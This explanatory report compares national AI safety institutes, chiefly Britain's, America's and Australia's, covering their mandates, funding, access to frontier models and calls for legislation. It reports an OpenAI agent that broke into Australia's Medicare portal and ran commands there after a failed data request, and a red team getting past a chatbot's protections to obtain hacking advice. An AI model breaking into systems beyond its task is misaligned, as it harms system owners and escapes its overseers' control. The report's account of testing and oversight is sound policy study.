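# National AI safety institutes: their mandates, and what small states can sustain

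## What national AI safety institutes are for

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates AI systems and advises the state on their risks. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Britain and the United States launched the first two institutes in November 2023, Japan followed in February 2024, and by July 2026 nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of such bodies. The British institute has called itself the AI Security Institute since February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later, but "AI safety institute" is still the generic term.

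Most of the early work concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models and run most of the tests on them. The UK government (2023), in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said it was founding its own body partly because nobody outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. It gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute investigates, and ministers, regulators and the companies decide how to act on its findings.

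### What an institute is not

The British institute's mandate (the tasks and limits that a founding law, decision or policy document sets for a body) excludes regulation, so it cannot order a company to act or penalise it for refusing. The institute does not certify any system as safe, and it is not responsible for a company's decision to release one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds no hard regulatory powers in any of them. The paper counts this as a strength because a small body of specialists that does not issue licences, impose fines or allocate budgets can move quickly, stay out of political fights and work closely with companies. The drawback is that such a body sees only what companies agree to show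 it.

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization are slow because they work by agreement among many parties. Safety institutes can supply them with material. In May 2026 NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, announced a task group of outside organisations that will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI, and submit them to a standard-setting process that the private sector leads. In Britain, Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024, a separate AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute was responsible for setting official standards, while the safety institute concentrated on the earlier work of developing standards and on cooperation around them.

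University researchers can study the same models with the same methods, but they choose their own questions and have no official role in government. The UK government argued that only governments can test for certain national security dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Government status probably also helps the institutes get access to companies' models. Araujo and colleagues suggest that it strengthened the institutes' position in negotiations, since a firm that refuses a voluntary request risks a compulsory one later.

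It is harder to keep an institute separate from a national AI office, which sets policy and promotes the use of AI, often across the whole government. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that Britain gave safety research and testing to the new institute, while the science and technology ministry kept the work of finding new public-sector uses of AI and strengthening national capability. Araujo and colleagues approve of the institute's narrow remit because a body responsible for everything to do with AI would lose its focus on the most advanced systems. This division requires a ministry with enough staff to do the remaining work.

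### Three functions around one activity

Araujo and colleagues sorted the work of the three early institutes into research, standards and cooperation. They treated evaluation as central because all three kinds of work depend on it.

Research means producing new knowledge about risks, mostly by experiment. One British project in 2024 explored safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Evaluations supply much of the evidence for these arguments. Standards work turns findings into guidance for others. Japan's institute, for example, drew up a "crosswalk" comparing the country's AI guidelines for business with the risk management framework that NIST had published for American organisations. An example of cooperation is the first international report on the state of the science, which the British institute ran. The governments at the 2023 summit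 commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The report summarised existing research and, by design, recommended no policies.

The scheme is useful, but it rests on little evidence. Of the three institutes in what Araujo and colleagues call the first wave, only the British one had published substantial work on concrete evaluations by October 2024. The American institute had detailed plans. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would use tests developed by its partners. Britain's own list of functions also differed from the one Araujo and colleagues drew up. It named evaluations, foundational research and information exchange, with no separate entry for standards.

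Japan's choice still matters for smaller countries, because even a rich state with many engineers decided at the outset to use existing tests rather than develop its own.

### From a test to advice

A few months after its launch, the UK AI Safety Institute set out its procedure in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The first step is to choose a risk, and the institute named four areas: misuse, especially for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; the effects of AI systems on individuals and society; systems that act autonomously online; and the strength of the safeguards that developers build in. Most of these are model risks, which come from a model's capabilities. Deployment risks arise where people use a system, as when a bank's software wrongly denies an applicant credit or a chatbot fails in a local language. The institute examined some of these too. In one early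 test, its staff asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers and found that the answers changed with the parents' social class.

The institute also had to choose which models to test, since it could not test every release. It estimated which ones might have dangerous capabilities from rough indicators, such as the computing power used in training, and from how many people would be able to use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises later advice from France's institute for evaluators with few resources. The advice is to settle first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change it, and then to start with light tests to learn whether deeper ones are worth the expense.

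The institute next needs access to the model. The most valuable kind is pre-deployment access, which lets the institute test a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix any problems the testers find. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that covered research, testing and evaluation. The British institute also relies on voluntary agreements for access.

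Testing then moves from broad, inexpensive automated question sets to slower, narrower methods. The British institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models from 2021 to 2023 and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60%. Staff use such scores to decide where to send specialists for red-teaming, in which experts probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. A high score on microbiology questions does not show that a novice could make a weapon, so the institute planned "human uplift" studies to assess how much a malicious user would gain from the model over existing tools such as web search. AI agents, which plan over many steps and use tools such as a browser, need separate tests because the danger comes from their actions as much as from their knowledge.

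The institute gives its findings to the developer as feedback, without guaranteeing their accuracy, and the developer decides whether to repair, delay or release the model. Under the founding plan, the institute also works with a central AI risk team in its ministry to inform policymakers and regulators of what it finds. The UK government also committed to sharing results with other countries where companies will deploy the models, when it can do so safely. This commitment is probably the most important part of the mandate for countries that will use these systems without ever testing them, though Britain judges what is safe to share.

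The last step is deciding what to publish. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential because developers or others could manipulate a test if they knew its contents. It publishes selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security material. Canada's institute argued in 2026 for openness about the purpose and method of each test, except for data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats and knowledge of how to get round safeguards. Under either policy, the public sees only part of the evidence. Ministers may see more, but they can act on it only through other means, such as a regulator, a purchasing rule or a new law.

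### From Bletchley to the international network

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government created in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the taskforce would become an institute (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It launched on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to be partners from the start, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

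At the summit, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which identified frontier AI as the source of the gravest risks and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* records that only 11 countries agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration supporting cooperation among institutes, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network's launch. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul declaration but did not become members in their own right, while Kenya joined without having signed. China, which had taken part at Bletchley, did not join, as Silicon UK's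 *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out.

In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". The second phrase could include a country that had no institute yet. The statement committed members to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. On inclusion, members promised to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development", but they qualified each promise with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", and the statement offered no funding for any of them.

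In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the statement to 8 December. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute listed the same ten members that had met in San Francisco: the European Union, Britain, France, Canada, the United States, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia.

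The new name fits what the network now produces. Members have run joint tests, and in July 2026 they completed their first common guidance, on how to run an evaluation. It covers choosing benchmarks that suit the question, keeping settings the same so that results are comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. It does not include judgements about which models are dangerous. The guidance may be useful to small teams, since anyone can follow a published method without a company's permission.

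### The European exception

The EU AI Office belongs to the network and enforces law. It began work in early 2024, after the adoption of the EU AI Act. Araujo and colleagues describe its mandate as much broader and stronger than that of the first institutes, because it regulates the AI market across the EU. But much of its work resembles theirs. It has an AI safety unit and treats evaluating general-purpose models as a core activity.

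A British official who wants to see a model has to ask for access, whereas the European office can cite a legal duty. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and it also covers model evaluations, risk reduction, serious incident reporting and cybersecurity. A code of practice gives companies a simpler way to comply, and those that decline to follow it must prove their compliance by other, more burdensome means.

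Araujo and colleagues doubted that other countries should copy this. They thought that in most places an institute would do its core work better if it left regulation to others, though they conceded that a single agency with both technical skill and legal power might write better rules. Relying on goodwill has since come to look riskier. In September 2026, according to press reports, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days. A legal duty might not have prevented this, because the obstacle was another government. Companies also comply with European law partly because they want to sell to some 450 million people, so a country of one million could pass the same law without gaining the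 same influence.

### The model and the small state

The Commonwealth and the World Bank commonly define a small state as one with about 1.5 million people or fewer. Eswatini and most Caribbean countries fit this definition. Singapore, with about six million people, does not, though it is small compared with Britain or Japan. A government that cannot pay for a technical body itself may turn to a donor (a foreign government, development agency or foundation).

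High-income countries had set up every institute that existed in 2024, as Araujo and colleagues observed, and the design assumes resources those countries had, starting with access to AI developers. The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and agreements with the American firms, although The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes it as home to no major developer. The first four countries to sign security partnerships with OpenAI were all large, rich economies. South Korea became the fourth in June 2026, after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (IANS, 2026).

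Developers have begun to make wider promises. In the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, committed to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had yet explained how the signatories would enforce the call. A small state such as Eswatini or Barbados cannot tell from this pledge whether the companies would let its testers examine their models.

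Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year and the American one's at $10 million. The American figure probably understates what a small state would need, because the American institute sits inside a standards agency that already has laboratories and staff. A small state setting up a new body would have to pay for much of that itself.

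A small state with the money and access to test models would still have to consider what its tests added. Araujo and colleagues noticed that the early institutes mostly ran general evaluations, not specific to their own countries, and expected diminishing returns as more governments repeated them. One good test is enough to establish that a model can help with a cyberattack, and the finding applies in Eswatini as it does in England. But a British test of deployment risks will not show how a lending model treats applicants in Eswatini, or whether a health chatbot gives sound advice in siSwati. Araujo and colleagues also report an argument by critics at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that testing a model in isolation cannot show its effects where people use it. If the critics are right, the most useful tests for a small state are tests of models in local use, which the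 founding institutes have had little reason to run.

In September 2026 the leaders of 22 countries, including Kenya and Singapore, issued a joint statement on AI safety. One of its demands, as The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations* summarises it, is that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A state might get that access from a neighbour, a donor or a shared body without having its own institute. Araujo and colleagues had already raised the possibility of regional institutes for groups of smaller countries, with the EU as a parallel. The network's membership partly supports this idea. None of the nine countries in it is a small state, and small states such as Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus and Estonia are represented only because the European Union holds a seat on behalf of its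 members.

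## United Kingdom: testing frontier models without legal powers

Other governments have begun to treat the British institute as a blueprint, according to the Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In April 2026 the institute tested a model that its developer, Anthropic, thought too dangerous to release to the public. The institute had no legal right to see the model and relied on Anthropic's consent. Seven months later a committee of MPs concluded that such voluntary agreements were not enough and asked for a law.

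### From taskforce to security institute

Ministers created the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to build up Britain's own ability in foundation models and to make them safe. According to the transcript of a House of Lords committee hearing later that year, the chair observed that the government had turned more towards safety and risk once the taskforce was at work, and asked whether Britain meant to become a hub for safety or to profit from the new models. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, replied that this might be a false choice, since people would adopt AI only if they had good reason to trust it.

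After that year's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for legislation, MPs asked Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, whether an AI bill was coming. She said no, according to another UK Parliament transcript, and pointed to Britain's spending on AI safety. Testing without legislating was therefore a deliberate choice from the start, and it continued after the change of government in July 2024.

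In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks that affect security, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. After this, work like the early test of career advice for fictional teenagers no longer had an obvious place in the mandate.

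The renaming pushed the institute further towards model risks. This was a loss for countries that import their AI systems, because the work Britain dropped was the closest to their own problems. In a December 2025 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one MP criticised the shift and asked ministers to give safety and security equal importance.

Despite its new name, the institute continued to study how AI systems persuade people and the danger that people might lose control of AI. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could outpace people's ability to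 oversee and control it.

### Money and staff

The taskforce started in 2023 with £100 million, and a 2025 settlement funded the institute for several years. By mid-2026 its total government backing was £360 million, according to The Indian Express. An opinion column in Mint put its yearly budget at about £66 million that September. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million.

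The Indian Express put the institute's staff at roughly 100, recruited from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). If his figure leaves out managers and administrators, the whole institute is larger. Even with 200 people, £66 million a year comes to £330,000 per person, well above a civil service salary. The rest has to pay for things such as computing and outside research.

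The institute competes for staff with the companies it tests. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the red team, took the job instead of one at a technology company in San Francisco. Part of the attraction is presumably the chance to work on the newest models, which few employers outside the industry can offer.

### How voluntary access works

In exchange for voluntary access, the red team tells a company what it found. The company then tries to fix the problems and reports back. Davies's team needed about six hours to get past the protections on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

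Developers were slower to cooperate at first. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concern at suggestions that some of them had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to do so at Bletchley. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any company that had refused and to publish its reasons. Two years later a minister told the Commons, in an answer carried by Westminster Brief, that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and described it as one of the only laboratories in the world to have done so. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a briefing to weeks of testing, though.

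Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared that people could use it to find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Congressman Andy Ogles, evidently speaking of Mythos, told a hearing in June that roughly 50 large companies had received the model so that they could repair their own systems first (*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Hendrix, 2026). Outside the United States, the British institute was the only government organisation to get access for safety testing.

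The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, though it may have begun testing earlier. It reported that Mythos did better on cyber tests than earlier models and could attack small, weakly defended networks in simulation without human help. But nobody was defending these test networks, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation. Security experts cited the findings widely, and governments and firms without access to the model could use them to check the developer's claims.

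Findings from tests like this also appear in the documents that developers publish about their models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from its American counterpart.

The White House request of September 2026 showed that a company's consent is not always enough. By mid-October the institute was again receiving major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reported that MPs on another inquiry saw American restrictions on some AI models, including Anthropic's, as a warning that Britain should not depend on allies for technologies that matter to its economy and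 security.

### The American centre

Most of these companies are based in the United States, but the US testing body has less money than Britain's and probably less influence. The US AI Safety Institute opened inside NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

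Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the centre's new tasks, which included helping companies write voluntary security standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for threats to national security. The centre was also to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and covert malicious behaviour, and to resist what the administration saw as excessive regulation by other governments. Much of this testing resembles Britain's, but Lutnick also gave the centre the job of strengthening American industry, and the British institute has no equivalent duty towards British firms.

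Britain and the United States moved away from the word "safety" within four months of each other, but they did not drop the same subjects. In 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities that advises it. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that one of the new consortium's six task groups deals with bias and the limitations of generative tools. Kyle, by contrast, had told the British institute not to work on bias.

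In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 12 October the American centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests the products of the world's richest AI companies on about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Transformer had earlier reported a smaller gap, with the British institute having almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff.

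Lack of influence is probably a bigger problem for the centre than money. According to Transformer, it has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI, but very little say. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead the centre, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but its results apparently counted for little against the views of presidential advisers and business leaders.

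That episode also shows that the American government can block a model. The department and the White House hold that power, and the centre can only inform them. In October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials into the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed the report and added that the centre has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The move might bring the officials closer to decisions, but it would also expose them more to politics.

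The British institute has no more legal authority than the American one, but its staff are closer to government decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director was formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks. These ties don't require a large budget, so a smaller state could copy them more easily than the institute's laboratory. But a prime minister who lost interest could quickly undo them.

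### The case for legal powers

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought this too weak a foundation. Its inquiry opened on 13 October 2026 with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. The committee put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from the institute and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It published its conclusions on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which it called the first report in a series.

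The committee praised the institute and did not ask to replace it. It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Access before release worked well in the Mythos test, and a law might add little in such a case. Examples of good cooperation are a weaker answer to the problem of disagreement, because a company can still release a model after receiving an alarming report from the institute.

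The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee heard that each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges for itself whether it has crossed it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Former employees also described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. Here the committee's case is stronger than the case for access alone, because outside testers may never learn what to look for unless insiders can speak.

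Access to models is one of ten gaps that the committee identified in British law. Others include the lack of an agreed definition of unacceptable harm, weak controls on what developers do with a model internally before release, and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, mainly those of open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and alter. Testing such a model after release is of limited use because the developer cannot recall it.

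To close these gaps, the committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce those decisions. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change to a system would require a new assessment.

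Keeping the institute out of enforcement is meant to protect its working relations with companies, but it may only partly succeed. Engineers who show a flaw to the institute's red team are now dealing with an adviser. Under the new system, they would know that the same evidence could lead a regulator to stop the release.

Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already asked for a regulator in September 2026, on wider grounds. It argued that British law applies to AI mostly at the point of use and so puts the burden on users instead of designers. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it proposed rules for the whole supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a right to challenge decisions that an AI system has helped to make. These concerns are close to the deployment risks that a small state faces, whereas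 the business committee's bill is aimed mainly at frontier developers.

### Whether goodwill is faster

The best argument against compulsion is the institute's record. It obtained Mythos when no other government body outside the United States did, not even the EU AI Office. The comparison is not quite fair, because the office could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, four months after the test, but the providers' duties were already in law.

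There are reasons to expect this. Companies can agree to a test in days, while a bill takes months to pass and a contested order could end up in court. Testing also benefits from having the developer's engineers on hand to explain how the system works and, sometimes, to switch off safeguards. A law can compel access to a model more easily than it can compel this kind of help. And a duty that applied only when a company released a model in Britain would have missed Mythos, since Anthropic was not releasing it. The committee's proposals avoid this last problem by covering models still in development.

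Companies can also change their minds about cooperating. The complaints of 2024 came months after the Bletchley agreement, and the heaviest sanction MPs could then suggest was naming the companies that refused. A company that expects an embarrassing result has the most reason to refuse, so voluntary access could fail in the cases where it matters most. So far there is no public example of a company refusing access to a dangerous model for this reason, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out if one had.

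A British law would also have limited reach. The business committee acknowledged that firms in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Parliament could threaten to keep a product out of the British market, which most firms would take seriously. Most small states have neither a market of that size nor the reputation that persuaded Anthropic to cooperate with London.

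### The government's position

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and that year's King's Speech repeated the commitment in similar terms. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), found in October that no such law had followed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government a power to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not yet used it.

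Narayan took a firmer line on 12 October, after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government promised to look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, in connection with a cyber security bill before the House of Lords. It also said it would build on two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the duty to report incidents might fall on the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not on the companies whose models carried it out.

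In the same speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also supports the case for giving the institute legal powers, since the four factory inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter the mills, while the institute's hundred experts have no such right of access to models.

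Burnham gave the government's latest position on 30 November, twelve days after the committee's report. He told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He wants the G20, which Britain leads in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers report risks and incidents, and independent experts check their work. At home he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered its expertise to other countries. Britain thus wants other governments to agree to independent checks that remain voluntary for British companies and their American rivals. By convention a government answers a select committee within two months, so its formal reply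 to the call for a bill is due in mid-January 2027.

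## Australia, Germany and Malaysia: writing a mandate for a new institute

Australia, Germany and Malaysia each announced an institute between November 2025 and July 2026. All three could study Britain's institute, and Germany openly modelled its own on it, but none copied the British mandate. Australia put its institute in a ministry and asked it to cover almost every kind of harm. Germany started with staff from two existing agencies and left the rest for later. Malaysia launched its institute together with a state company for AI policy.

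### Australia: a hub inside a ministry

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 and placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. According to ABC News (2026), ministers dropped their earlier proposals for a single AI Act, a central regulator and an expert advisory body, and decided to rely on existing regulators, each dealing with AI in its own field. The institute's job was to supply those regulators with technical knowledge.

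Early reports made the institute sound more powerful than it is. iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* described an industry watchdog that would make AI companies obey Australian law, but noted that the government had not explained how. The National AI Plan later kept agencies and regulators responsible for harms in their own areas, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The institute monitors and tests AI systems, shares what it learns and gives the regulators independent advice.

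Under the plan, the institute is to study both "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms, which are roughly model risks and deployment risks. The Australian remit is therefore wider than the British one has been since February 2025. Some researchers had wanted a narrower remit. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age that other parts of government already dealt with current risks. He wanted the institute's leader to focus on frontier models and to have enough credibility in Silicon Valley to negotiate access to them.

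The government chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher who worked on responsible AI for the Royal Australian Air Force. She kept that post, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*. She told a forum that she would address immediate harms, especially to marginalised people, as well as frontier risks. The advertisement for her job, *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*, lists it at Band 1, the lowest of the three senior executive grades in the Australian public service. Several layers of officials separate a head at that grade from the minister, whereas the British institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister directly.

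The institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, gives the total as A$29.4 million and asks whether it is enough. It compares this with about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review, A$50 million over five years for Canada's, and A$11 million a year for Singapore's, although Singapore has less than a quarter of Australia's population. Australia gave its institute a wider remit than Britain's and about a fifteenth of the money. The institute cannot cover its whole mandate on this budget, so its head has to make choices that ministers avoided. The Australian newsletter webcam, in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, called the choice of risks "fairly consequential" for this reason.

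The institute had nonetheless begun work by July 2026. According to a government statement published that month by the Attorney-General's Department, it had started testing frontier systems and had finished a project with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on what can go wrong when AI agents interact. It was also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to their users' goals and values.

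In 2026 Australia also agreed to a memorandum of understanding with Britain, under which the two institutes will share findings on AI capabilities, jointly research new ways to measure and test risks, develop common good practice and exchange staff. The staff exchanges may help a small team most, because people learn much of the skill of testing frontier models by doing it. But as ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes it, the memorandum does not promise Australians access to unreleased models, which Britain itself sees only with the developers' consent.

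### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI safety institute might expect to be called on after such an event, but Australia's seems to have played little part.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run its own commands on the server. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

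OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The AI Safety Institute, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, without any formal notice of the breach.

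Services Australia's cyber staff confirmed the weakness and began to repair it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, then joined a forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up a taskforce to review the government's handling of such incidents. Neither this article nor the reports of the review name the institute among the investigators, though it may have contributed to the review, since government bodies responsible for AI took part. This division of labour was reasonable because the first job was to secure a government server. But the institute was the only Australian body with a mandate to understand how such an agent behaves, and nobody was required to tell it about the incident quickly.

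### A regulator after all

On 10 November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator with power to fine companies. His government had dropped the idea of a central regulator less than a year earlier, choosing to rely on existing ones.

Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) lists six duties for companies that want to run advanced AI in Australia. They would have to:

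- protect their models during development and use
- identify and manage severe risks
- allow independent evaluation of safety and security
- notify the government quickly of incidents
- publish their safety and governance frameworks
- keep up with the standards as these change.

The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, which would apply to companies that had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

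In the new arrangement, the institute supplies technical expertise and the regulator enforces the rules. The British business committee asked for a similar division eight days later. The boundary is still unclear, because HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the regulator will also be able to evaluate models independently. A third body, the Office of AI, has overseen the design of national standards since July. These bodies could compete for the same few specialists unless the legislation expected in 2027 makes clear who tests models.

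The incident also showed the weakness of the original design. An institute that advises regulators is useful only if one of them has powers that apply to the case. The Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and it was doubtful whether the agent's access had broken any law.

### Germany: two agencies and an unfinished plan

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute. Germany had endorsed the idea at the Seoul summit two years earlier. The matter became more urgent because the federal government at first had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted "top expertise from world-class experts" who could test such models quickly and advise the government, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut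 für bessere Risikoanalyse*.

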